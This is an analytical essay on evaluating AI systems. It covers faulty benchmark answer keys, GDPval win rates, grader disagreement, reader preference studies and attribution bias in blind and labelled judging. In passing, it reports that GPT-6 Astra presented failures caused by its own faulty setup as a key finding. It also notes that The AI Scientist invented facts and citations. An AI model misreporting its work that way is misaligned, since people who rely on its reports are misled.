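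An answer key puts a ceiling on the score of any system that is better than the people who wrote it. If the key is wrong on a share *e* of the questions, then

measured score = *a* × (1 − *e*) + *m* × *e*

where *a* is the system's accuracy on the questions with a correct key, and *m* is how often it gives the same wrong answer as the key on the others. With *e* = 0.1, a system that is always right scores 90%. Another system that is right on 95% of the sound questions, and repeats half of the key's mistakes, scores 90.5% and so appears to be slightly better. A system that exactly imitated the experts, mistakes included, would get 100%.

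Errors in an answer key limit how high a system can score, but this limit matters little while systems are weak. If a system is 40% accurate, a key that is wrong on one question in ten lowers its score by about four points, which few people would notice. Near the limit, most of the system's remaining "errors" may be mistakes in the key, and scores can level off even while systems improve.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), faculty and graduate researchers examined 308 apparent AI errors on six sets of physics questions. The AI system was wrong in only 19 cases, or 6%. In 194, the question or its reference solution was faulty. One question, for example, asked for an energy without specifying which of two conventions to use, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four. In the other 95, the grading program or model had rejected a correct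 answer. One such answer gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), which equals the key's √6P/18.

Experts wrote the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test for AI systems, but 86 of the 98 apparent errors on them came from faulty questions or solutions. After Ansari and colleagues removed the faulty items and corrected the grading, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47% to 79%. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because the number of questions fell from 202 to 116.

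Corrections like these can also be lopsided. On four of the six question sets, the auditors checked only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every time. This kind of audit finds errors in the answer key that lower the AI system's score but misses those that raise it, because a wrong answer that matches the key is marked correct. The risk is small when the answer is a long decimal, but larger on a multiple-choice test, where the system's answer and the key can easily be the same wrong option.

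Experts in physics could at least redo the calculation and admit the mistake. A disagreement about whether a conference should accept a paper is much harder to settle. Lu and colleagues built an automated reviewer and used past ICLR decisions as ground truth. On papers from 2025, its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers, was 66%. They compare this with 66% for human reviewers, a figure from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment that measures how well one committee's decisions predict a second committee's.

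Even a perfect judge of papers would score well below 100% on this test, because the conference's decisions are so inconsistent. Although their averages were equal, the automated reviewer was far more lenient than a second human committee. It accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with the committee's 17%, and rejected 17% of the papers that the conference had accepted, compared with the committee's 52%. This leniency is a serious drawback if the purpose is to keep wrong papers out.

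Getting the right answer to a well-defined problem is also only part of research. Chandra and colleagues point out that somebody must first choose a question worth asking and turn it into a calculation. In their experience, which they say they can't quantify, current agents tend to propose problems full of details that physicists find uninteresting. Ansari and colleagues had a similar experience when they gave GPT-based agents several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents did not fully solve any of them. An accuracy of 98% is therefore much stronger evidence that agents can calculate than that they can do physics.

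### What referees take on trust

There is a reasonable case for leaving peer review alone. Referees judge the manuscript, and at conferences such as NeurIPS they are not supposed to know who wrote it. A valid argument is still valid if an AI system wrote it. On this view, it matters little that the surgeons in Ramos's review could hardly tell AI manuscripts from human ones, because they didn't need to.

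Expert approval of a result is convincing when the paper contains all of the evidence for it. A referee can follow a proof line by line, and a computer can check some proofs completely. Anyone with enough skill can likewise repeat the calculations in TheoPhysEval. Whether the steps are correct doesn't depend on the author's honesty or competence.

Most of the evidence for an experimental result lies outside the paper. If a table gives an average over five runs, a referee can judge whether the conclusion follows from the table, but usually can't tell whether there were really five runs, whether the program did what the text describes, or whether the author made 50 runs and kept the best five. The reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues had the complete code but spent an average of only 53 minutes on projects that had taken about 103 hours, so they must have taken most of the work on trust.

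Referees could extend this trust without knowing the author's name because it rested on assumptions about scientists in general. They assumed that someone who had spent months on an experiment would probably have noticed if the results made no sense, and that someone who could describe a method clearly had probably understood it. Neither assumption is safe with AI work. Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementations of the main idea among The AI Scientist's common failures, along with invented facts and inaccurate citations. One of its papers credited a well-known type of neural network to a 2016 work by the wrong author instead of the 1997 paper that introduced it. A knowledgeable referee might catch that, but would have to read the code to discover that an experiment had tested something other than what the paper claimed. The researchers had already checked the code for the three workshop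 papers, so the referees didn't have to look for such errors.

Human authors also make such mistakes, and a few invent their data. The *BMJ* reviewers missed most of the planted errors long before language models could write a paper. If referees find only about a third of the serious errors, then the reliability of published papers depended mostly on their authors.

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts, 100 of which have one major flaw, and publishes every manuscript in which its referees find nothing wrong. If three referees read each manuscript and each has a 30% chance of spotting the flaw, 34 of the 100 get through, and about 4% of the published papers are flawed. If half of the manuscripts have a flaw, 172 get through and the share rises to 26%. The journal would then need nine referees for each manuscript to bring the share back to about 4%.

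AI could also reduce the share of flawed manuscripts. On TheoPhysEval, GPT-6 Astra made fewer errors than the experts who had written the solutions. But the open model GLM 5.3 solved only 21 of the 50 problems, and a referee may be unable to tell from a well-written manuscript which kind of model did the calculations.

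## What do blind preference ratings say about an AI system?

A referee may not know which model did the calculations in a manuscript, but a developer testing a model knows what produced each piece of work. To claim that the model is as good as an expert, the developer also needs expert work on the same tasks and a safeguard against people selecting the model's best results, as happened with The AI Scientist. Many evaluations therefore fix the tasks in advance and use *pairwise comparison*, in which a judge sees two pieces of work on the same task and says which is better. The *win rate* is the share of these comparisons that one side wins.

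### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from the AI developer OpenAI, is one of the most thorough tests of this kind. It covers 44 occupations with large total wage bills and mostly digital work, chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own jobs. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the finished product, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. A task takes a professional seven hours on average. Other experts reviewed each task about five times before it was included. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the published scores come from 220 of them.

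Other experts from the same occupation graded the work. They received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled finished products, then ranked the products and explained their choices. Each comparison took over an hour. Each model did every task three times, and three experts judged each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or roughly a year of full-time work for one grader.

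OpenAI also trained an AI model to grade the work, because it is faster and cheaper than using human experts. This automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. OpenAI doesn't consider the grader a full substitute for the experts.

The comparisons were not fully blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style or content, and they acknowledge that graders may have worked out which model made a sample. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Graders who recognised AI work might have favoured it or marked it down, so it is hard to say whether this would have raised or lowered the scores.

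Each comparison used a single piece of human work, made by one professional. If that person also wrote the request, they knew what it was for, and a second professional given the same request might lose to them more often than not. Comparing two professionals' work on the same tasks would show what score an ordinary expert gets.

### From 48% to 85%

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the 2025 test. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

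The graders' reasons suggest that this ranking partly reflects formatting. Claude did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and getting calculations right. GPT-5 lost mainly because of its formatting. When the researchers told it to check how its files looked before submitting them, and to avoid odd characters and wordiness, its win rate rose by about five percentage points. The share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The same model can therefore score noticeably higher without knowing any more about the job.

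Counting ties along with wins also changes what a score means. If two equally good experts competed and graders called a tie 20% of the time, each would win 40% of comparisons and win or tie 60%. A win-or-tie score of 50% is therefore below parity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the public GDPval leaderboard reports both the win rate and the win-or-tie rate.

Scores have risen a lot since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. Differences of a couple of points probably mean little, since GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, below the standard version. These figures don't cover the strongest current models. OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

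### What disagreement does to a win rate

If experts disagree on 29% of comparisons, some of their verdicts must be wrong, provided that one of the two works really is better. A simple model shows how much this matters. Say that there are no ties and each grader picks the better work with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.71

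This gives *q* ≈ 0.82. If the AI system's work really is better on 80% of tasks, its measured win rate is then

0.80 × 0.82 + 0.20 × 0.18 ≈ 0.69

The AI system's measured win rate includes most of the comparisons it should win and a few it should lose. Under these assumptions, the measured rate is about a third closer to 50% than the true rate. A true rate of 20% appears as 31%, and a true rate of 50% does not change.

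Noise like this raises the score of the weaker side. The models were weaker in 2025 and the professionals probably are now, so the models may have improved by more than the scores show.

Averaging more votes would make the 69% more precise but would not fix the problem. Taking the majority vote of three graders on each pair would help by raising the measured win rate to about 75%, because the majority is right about 92% of the time.

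GDPval doesn't quite fit this model, because graders can call a tie. The model also implies that no system could score above 82%, but GPT-5.5 has scored 84.9%. Ties count in the AI system's favour, and graders presumably make fewer mistakes when one piece of work is much better than the other. So the calculation shows the direction of the error, but it isn't a sound way to correct a published score.

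An automated grader that was always right would agree with a human expert 82% of the time, since it would differ only when the expert was wrong. The actual grader's 66% agreement is therefore further from a perfect grader's result than a comparison with 71% suggests. Under the same assumptions, 66% agreement means that the grader is right about 75% of the time, compared with 82% for an expert. If it learned some of the experts' mistakes in training, it is less accurate than that.

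Errors that graders share are more dangerous than random ones. If polish leads graders to pick the AI work in 30% of the cases where the human work is better, and they never make the opposite error, a system whose work is better in 40% of comparisons will win 58% of them.

The 29% may instead reflect differences in what experts want. Two accountants, for example, may prefer different versions of the same report without either being wrong. In that case, there is no true win rate of 80% hidden by noise, and 69% is the share of expert opinion that favors the AI system.

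### Trained writers and general readers

Differences in taste are easier to see in fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers and three AI models write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Nearly all the writers came from leading American creative writing programmes. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

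The readers saw one pair of passages at a time, one human and one AI, in random order and without labels. They chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The trained readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people from an online panel.

The researchers tested AI writing in two forms. In the first, they gave all three models the same instructions as the writers, along with some examples. In the second, they *fine-tuned* ChatGPT separately for each of 30 authors, training it further on that author's complete works.

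Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread here. They divide the odds that a reader picks the AI passage by the odds that the reader picks the human one. When readers must choose one or the other, the odds ratio is the square of the odds of picking the AI passage. If readers pick it 74% of the time, the odds are about 2.8 to 1, but the odds ratio is about 8. The table's fine-tuned percentages come from the study, and the prompted ones are calculated from its odds ratios.

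| Readers | Question | Odds ratio, prompted AI | Chose prompted AI | Odds ratio, fine-tuned AI | Chose fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Closer in style | 0.16 | about 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained | Better written | 0.13 | about 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General | Closer in style | 1.06 | about 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General | Better written | 1.82 | about 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

The study describes the first two results for prompted AI as six- to eight-fold preferences for human writing. On this conversion, the trained readers chose the human passage two and a half to three times as often as the AI one, which is still a clear preference.

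For the same prompted passages, trained readers thought the people wrote better, while general readers thought the models did. Someone who wanted to show that AI had overtaken human writers could have done so in 2025 just by choosing general readers as judges.

The trained readers also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. On the quality of prompted passages, their kappa was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the general readers. This means two trained readers agreed on about 77% of pairs, and two general readers on about 55%. The study had enough general readers to measure their average preference quite precisely, but that average is of very little use for predicting which passage the next reader will like.

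After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI writing, general readers by a wider margin. The trained readers also agreed more with each other about quality, with kappa rising to 0.67, so confusion among them can't explain the reversal.

Much of the change seems to have come from removing AI mannerisms. Pangram, the commercial detector that later flagged the prize stories, flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. Trained readers were less likely to prefer prompted passages that Pangram scored as more AI-like. Stylistic features, mainly cliché density, accounted for only about 16% of that effect. The experiment doesn't show whether the trained readers disliked the mannerisms as bad writing or guessed that AI was involved and marked the passages down.

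A claim about an AI system needs to define the system carefully, including whether the model was prompted or fine-tuned. A developer who tested only prompting would have concluded that ChatGPT couldn't match trained writers at this task, but it could after fine-tuning, at a median cost of $81 per author. A poor result shows that one setup failed, and a better setup may already exist.

The wins have limits too. The fine-tuned models had trained on everything the author had published, while the human writers were imitating someone else's voice. The passages were also only 450 words long, so the wins don't show that the models could sustain a plot for 300 pages. These models are old, however, and current ones may do better with longer work.

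*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the AI was prompted, and AI writing in 62% when it was fine-tuned. The first figure is higher than the 71% to 73% implied by the table, and the second is between the table's 58% and 74%. The writers, models and target authors seem to be the same as in the earlier paper, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The 131 general readers were a different sample, and they preferred AI writing under both conditions.

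The second paper also covers the reasons readers gave for their preferences. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and organisation, and often said that a passage was "easier to follow". Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. The two groups were judging almost different things, and a passage can be easier to follow because it lacks qualities that experts admire.

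### Winning a comparison and meeting a standard

A comparison shows which of two works is better, but not whether either is good enough, which is what an employer usually wants to know. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) praises the care that went into GDPval but says that relying on benchmarks to predict when AI will take over a job is "fundamentally flawed".

Later that year, Epoch AI tested six models on its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design. The models had about as much context as a new employee, their own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

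In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch's staff graded AI-written pieces against the standards they apply to each other's work. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if a colleague had submitted it.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. In another task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a cluttered chart, while the human designer's was simple and clean.

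*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Again, no model met the employee standard, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The same month, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* had a section headed "Professional outputs that match industry standards". Both descriptions could be fair, since an industry may accept work that a small research group would send back.

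Epoch's standard is strict, and the zero is partly a result of the test's design. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right in one try and Epoch has partly automated that step. Excluding tasks that AI can already do tends to lower its measured success rate. The sample is also small and comes from one employer. A good employee's first draft may come back with comments too, so work that is sent back isn't necessarily useless.

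### How a winner can be sent back

A hypothetical example shows how an AI system can have a high win rate and still produce work that an employer would reject. Every task has ten requirements, and the employer needs all ten to be met. The AI system meets each requirement with probability 0.9 and the professional with probability 0.8, independently. Graders prefer whichever work meets more requirements.

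The AI system then wins 62% of comparisons and ties 21%, so it wins or ties about 84%, close to GPT-5.5's score on GDPval. But its work meets all ten requirements only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so the employer sends back about two pieces in three. The professional's work meets all ten only 11% of the time. Doing better than that professional is an achievement, but it doesn't mean the work is ready to use.

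The same arithmetic explains why 65% on Epoch's rubric is so far from 100%. A system that meets each of ten independent requirements 65% of the time meets all ten about once in 75 attempts. At 80%, it does so about once in nine. A system can therefore improve a lot while hardly any of its work is acceptable, and after that the amount of acceptable work may rise quickly.

Comparisons can also make an AI system look worse than it is. If the professional's work is superb, the system might lose nine comparisons out of ten even though any client would gladly accept its work.

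Ratings also depend on the conditions of the test. GDPval gives the model a precise request with the full context, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context. At work, much of the job is finding out what the client needs. Some mistakes are also hard to see in a comparison. A grader with an hour to judge several hours' work might well take GPT-6 Astra's false finding about the other models for an interesting result.

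The Remote Labor Index also compares AI with professionals, but its results are very different. It uses freelance projects such as 3D models, architecture, video and web apps. Human evaluators judge whether a client would accept the AI system's work as at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 met this standard on 6.3% of projects, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, on 15.8%. The best result was 2.5% when the index first came out.

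GPT-5.5 matched professionals 84.9% of the time on GDPval and 6.3% on the other test. Some of the difference must come from the projects, since GDPval has more documents and spreadsheets and fewer animations. Some may come from asking evaluators to think like a paying client. Neither number is the rate at which GPT-5.5 matches experts in general, because a win rate depends on the tasks, the people the model is compared with, and the question the judges are asked.

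Some evaluators now measure preference and standards separately. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, uses pass-or-fail checks for instructions, evidence and conclusions, and pairwise comparisons with another model's work for depth of analysis and presentation. This makes it easy to spot a model that wins only on presentation.

### When experts cannot rank the work

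Graders in GDPval often disagreed, but their verdicts still had something in common, which isn't always true of expert panels. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems do better medical research when they have a package of instructions and tools. The researchers work for AIPOCH, the company whose package they tested.

Six models had to plan an analysis of public genetic data to predict which lung cancer patients would respond to immunotherapy. They produced 21 reports, 12 of them with the package. Two experts scored each report from 1 to 7 without knowing whether it was made with the package. The reports made with the package averaged 5.50 and the others 5.11, a difference that was not statistically significant.

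The two experts' scores for the same report differed by 0.67 points on average. A large enough sample can reveal an average difference smaller than the typical disagreement, so that alone wouldn't ruin the study. The bigger problem is the intraclass correlation, which was −0.15 for a single expert's score and −0.36 for the average of the two.

Researchers have to estimate this share of variation from the scores, and the estimate falls below zero when the reports' average scores differ by less than random disagreement between the experts would produce. For example, if one expert gives two reports 5 and 6 and the other gives them 6 and 5, both reports average 5.5, and all of the variation is disagreement. The negative value is best interpreted as a reliability of about zero, with a lot of uncertainty because there were only 21 reports.

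The two experts may still be competent. Their scores were within about two thirds of a point on a seven-point scale, which is fairly close, so they seem to have agreed that most of the reports were decent. The reports may also have been too similar in quality for anyone to rank. But the scores can't serve as ground truth for which report is better. Even a perfect automated grader's scores would hardly correlate with the experts' scores, and a grader trained on those scores would mostly learn noise.

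Averaging usually makes a panel more reliable, as it did with the 106 students who rated poems, but it only works if the judges agree to some extent on how the works differ. If they don't, adding more experts won't help much. Yao and colleagues say their result is a reason to run larger studies, not evidence that the package reliably improves the work.

Four biomedical reviewers without specialist knowledge also rated the reports. With the package, their scores for reports by the model Kimi K2.6 rose by 1.68 points, while the experts' scores didn't change. The comparison involves only three reports, so the difference may be due to chance. Yao and colleagues suggest that the package made the reports look more organised and usable without settling the experts' concerns about the evidence. Neither group checked whether the proposed genes predict how patients respond.

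### When preference is the goal

Preference ratings can be defended on the ground that some fields have nothing else to measure. If readers enjoy one story more than another, it would be strange to call them mistaken. A publisher of light fiction wants to know what its customers like, and a blind comparison measures that more directly than a professor's opinion would. The low agreement among general readers is also useful to such a publisher, because it suggests a market for several kinds of book.

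I think this defence is right about a lot of fiction, advertising and design, provided the judges resemble the people the work is for and experience it in roughly the way those people will. If the aim is to sell to the general public, the online panel meets the first condition better than the 28 trained writers do. Neither group meets the second very well, because they compared pairs of 450-word passages and people rarely read novels that way. Preferences between short passages also may not predict how readers would respond to many AI-written books. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI made creative writing less diverse overall, so a reader could prefer the AI passage every time and still be bored by a shop full of such books.

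In most of GDPval's occupations, the defence covers only part of the work. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that graders consider style, structure and appearance as well as correctness, and clients care about those things too. An ugly slide deck, for example, may fail to persuade anyone. But a client who preferred a set of accounts for its design would change their mind on finding that the total was wrong.

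A blind preference is a good guide when the judge would still hold it after learning more about the work, and a poor one when it depends on something the judge missed.

Fiction isn't an entirely safe case by this test. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon told 21 of the writers that they had preferred passages written by AI, many lost confidence in their taste. Some began to value writing for the process and intention behind it, which a blind comparison of two passages can't measure.

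## Should judges be told which work came from AI?

Learning where a work came from can change what people value in it, as it did for some of the writers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study. A judge's score may therefore depend partly on what the judge has heard or believes about the work's origin, an effect called *attribution bias*. Researchers measure it by changing the stated origin while keeping the work the same.

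### Swapping the labels

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one trivial story in 99 styles. A passenger argues with another man on a bus, and later a friend gives him fashion advice. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) took 30 of these versions in Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite a plain version of the story in each of the same 30 styles, with instructions as short as "Rewrite the story as a science fiction version".

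The judges were 556 people from an online panel and 13 AI models. Each person saw five pairs of passages and chose the passage in each pair that better matched the named style. One group saw no labels and no mention of AI, another saw correct labels, and a third saw swapped labels, so GPT-4's passage appeared as "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)".

People chose GPT-4's passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when they were swapped, an attribution bias of 13.7 percentage points. The AI models' bias was 34.3 points, and all 13 models were more biased than people were on average.

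An earlier experiment found a larger effect in people. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, had crowd workers compare human texts with texts by ChatGPT, Claude and Llama on three tasks, and collected 16,200 judgments. The table gives the share of judgments in favour of the AI text.

| Judges and task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Attribution bias (points) |
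|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 |
| AI models, literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 |
| People, rewording Wikipedia (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 33.2 |
| People, news summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 37.3 |
| People, persuasive writing (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 32.1 |

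The first two columns are the ones to compare when deciding whether to disclose origin, since no honest contest would swap the labels. In the Queneau experiment, GPT-4 lost 7.5 points with human judges when the texts were correctly labeled, enough to turn a small lead into a tie. With the crowd workers, the AI texts lost about 15 or 16 points.

Neither experiment used expert judges. The labels in the Queneau experiment named a famous author, so some of the bias may be respect for Queneau. Haverals and Martin got similar results with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they tested these labels only on AI models. The unlabelled condition in the study by Zhu and colleagues was not entirely blind, because the workers had to guess which text was human before choosing the better one.

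### Where labels matter less

Some experiments found little or no penalty for disclosing AI help. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) detected none in code review among software developers who routinely use AI, and its result was precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one Gai and colleagues had found earlier. The developers' familiarity with AI may explain this, but so may the wording of the disclosure, which named a person as the author and AI as a tool. When AI models reviewed scientific papers in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), their ratings did not fall significantly if a statement disclosed AI help with the writing, code or research, but did fall if it named an AI as the author.

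The bias can also favor work labelled as human rather than count against work labelled as AI. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people trusted the writer of a comment most when the label said "human" (3.69 on average). They trusted writers labelled as AI (2.93) about as much as writers with no label (2.83). The labels also biased people's judgments of fallacies more than language models' judgments. This is the reverse of the Queneau result, so AI judges aren't always more biased than people.

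### How a label changes what judges see

There is evidence that labels change how judges read particular features of a text, in addition to any point they might take off at the end for AI work.

In the Cockney version of Queneau's story, Wright spelled words as they sound, while GPT-4 mostly used slang such as "geezer". With correct labels, the AI models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 cases, and one praised Wright's "extensive phonetic representation". With swapped labels, they chose GPT-4's version in 35 of 39 cases, and one model criticized the same phonetic spelling, calling Wright's version "nearly incomprehensible".

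Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations. In each pair, the same model explained its choice between the same two texts, once with correct labels and once with the labels swapped. Swapping the labels reversed the model's choice in 32.5% of pairs. When both explanations discussed rule-following, the argument switched to favour the other text in 30.1% of cases, compared with 9.0% for clarity. Because the models wrote the explanations after choosing, these may be justifications rather than the real reasons.

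The people in that experiment gave no reasons, but those in another one did. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) asked 261 Japanese readers to rate the supposed writers of short texts. The researchers then told them that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of each text, highlighted those sentences, and asked for new ratings. GPT-4o had written all the texts, and the percentages and highlights were random.

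Ratings of the author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability fell further as the stated percentage of AI writing rose. In 132 of 929 explanations, readers mentioned a mechanical or unnatural style. They had already read the same sentences without knowing that AI was involved, and the highlighted sentences were no more AI-written than the rest.

A rule that judges can check may protect them from being swayed by the label. One of Queneau's exercises bans the letter "e". Wright's version never uses it, but GPT-4's uses it nine times. People chose GPT-4's version in 12 of 31 cases when the label was correct and in 6 of 33 when it credited a human. These are too few cases to show a difference, but there is no sign that people excused the mistakes when told a human had made them. The AI models, by contrast, chose GPT-4's version more often when it was credited to a human, 64% of the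 time compared with 29% under the correct label.

### Suspicion without a label

Judges who see no labels still form their own beliefs about whether a work came from AI. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems on a seven-point scale and then guessed who had written each one. After adjusting for differences between poems and between readers, they found that poems scored 0.89 points higher when the reader believed a person had written them. Labels, which the original researchers had shown to other participants, made a difference of 0.81 points.

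People may also infer a human author from liking something, so the similar sizes don't prove that belief changed the ratings. In the same paper, more than 9,000 people picked a favourite from 50 pictures. They judged their favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% when other people judged the same pictures. People can also infer an AI author from disliking something. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined Amazon reviews in which some readers used "AI-generated" as a general complaint about shallow writing, while others cited evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist.

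The best evidence about expert judges comes from university admissions. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), five admissions officers at an American public policy programme each rated up to 100 essays. The detector GPTZero classified about half of the essays as human-written and half as AI-written. The officers saw no labels, but they used six-point scales to score each essay's quality and how likely it was to be AI-written.

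Each step up in suspicion was associated with a quality score about a tenth of a point lower, after adjusting for an automated quality rating, the detector's verdict and the applicant's background. An essay that an officer considered "very likely AI" would score about half a point lower than a comparable one considered "very likely human". The detector's verdict made no clear difference after adjusting for suspicion, so the penalty seems to depend on what the officers believed about an essay's origin rather than on its actual origin. But the automated rating may have missed weaknesses in some of the suspected essays.

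Marking down AI essays could be a rough way of enforcing the programme's ban on AI, but the detector classed about a third of the suspected essays as human. If exactly half of all the essays were human, the officers suspected about 34% of the human ones. Those applicants lose marks for breaking a rule they followed. Unlike students accused because of a detector's result, they never find out and so cannot object.

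### How blind is a blind evaluation?

The main argument for hiding a work's origin is that it removes prejudice both for and against AI. Some readers in the study by Nakano and colleagues thought more highly of an author after learning that AI had helped. But hiding the origin only works if the judges can't guess it.

Suppose every judge takes one point off any work they believe is AI-made. With correct labels, AI works lose one point relative to human ones. Without labels, their average disadvantage is the share of AI works that judges suspect minus the share of human works they suspect. For judges like the eight urologists, who suspected 49% of AI abstracts and 38% of human ones, this is 0.11 points. For readers like the frequent AI users Russell and colleagues tested, who suspected 87% of AI works and 6% of human ones, it is 0.81 points.

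So blind evaluation removes most of the bias when judges are bad at recognising AI work, but little of it when they are good. GDPval's graders could recognise some models by their style, so they were probably somewhere in between. A comparison that is fair on average can still be unfair to individuals, since judges like the urologists would wrongly take a point off 38% of the human works.

### When judges need to know

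One argument for disclosure is that AI and people make different mistakes. A referee who knows that AI wrote a paper might check whether the references exist and whether the code does what the text describes. This argument is reasonable, but none of the experiments above tested whether labels help judges find errors. In the exercise without the letter "e", people were no more likely to reject the faulty version when it was labeled "AI". Referees could also run the same checks on every paper without knowing its origin.

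The other argument is that origin is sometimes part of what people value. One reader in the study by Nakano and colleagues said of an apology letter written partly with AI that they couldn't "help but question whether it's truly sincere". The doubt was reasonable, because an apology is worth little if the sender didn't mean it. A memoir likewise depends on someone having lived through the events, and a safety report on someone taking responsibility for it. Judges who score such a text blind can't take this into account.

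Blind scoring is the better default for a claim about the work, unless judges are also supposed to reward effort, experience or responsibility. A claim about the author requires knowing where the work came from, but an examiner can still mark the essay before asking who wrote it. Relying on authors to declare their own AI use may leave honest authors worse off than those who say nothing. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) cites substantial research in which declaring AI help changed how others judged a person's work and competence.

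Announcing a check for AI might also change what people write. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with access to the same AI chatbot, and warned 12 of them that a detection tool would analyse the result. Judges compared pieces by warned and unwarned writers and picked the warned writer's as human 54% of the time. The judges never saw the warning, so the experiment does not measure attribution bias. With so few writers, the small difference may be due to who happened to be in each group, especially as most of the submitted text came straight from the chatbot.

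Judges should not know which work came from AI when their verdicts are used to support a claim about an AI system. Human judges preferred GPT-4's passages to Queneau's when the passages were unlabelled, but the same passages roughly tied when they were correctly labelled. AI judges had the two tied without labels and preferred Queneau's by a wide margin with them. A developer could therefore get the more convenient result by choosing what to tell the judges.

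### Scoring twice

Judges don't have to choose between knowing and not knowing, because they can score the work before and after they learn its origin:

1. The judge scores the work without any information about origin.
2. The judge guesses whether a person or AI made it, and says how confident they are.
3. The organiser reveals the origin.
4. The judge scores the work again and explains any change.

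The first score is the best evidence about the work, as long as the judges' guesses show they didn't know its origin. If judges often guess correctly and with high confidence, the blinding has failed, and the first score may already contain the bias.

For this reason the change in score is easy to misread. Suppose a work deserves 8 out of 10, and a judge takes one point off whatever they believe is AI-made:

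| Origin | Judge's guess | First score | Second score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| AI | Human | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| Human | AI | 7 | 8 | +1 |
| Human | Human | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The judge is equally biased in all four cases, but the score changes only when the guess was wrong. Averaging over all the judges would therefore understate the bias. The third row shows how much lower a judge scores a human author's work when they suspect it came from AI, which an ordinary blind evaluation can't show.

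Judges' explanations for changing their scores help separate bias from better judgment. A judge who rereads the work and finds an invented reference has corrected the first score. If the judge says the author made too little effort, the organiser has to decide whether effort should count. But a judge who only now finds a sentence mechanical is probably reacting to the label.

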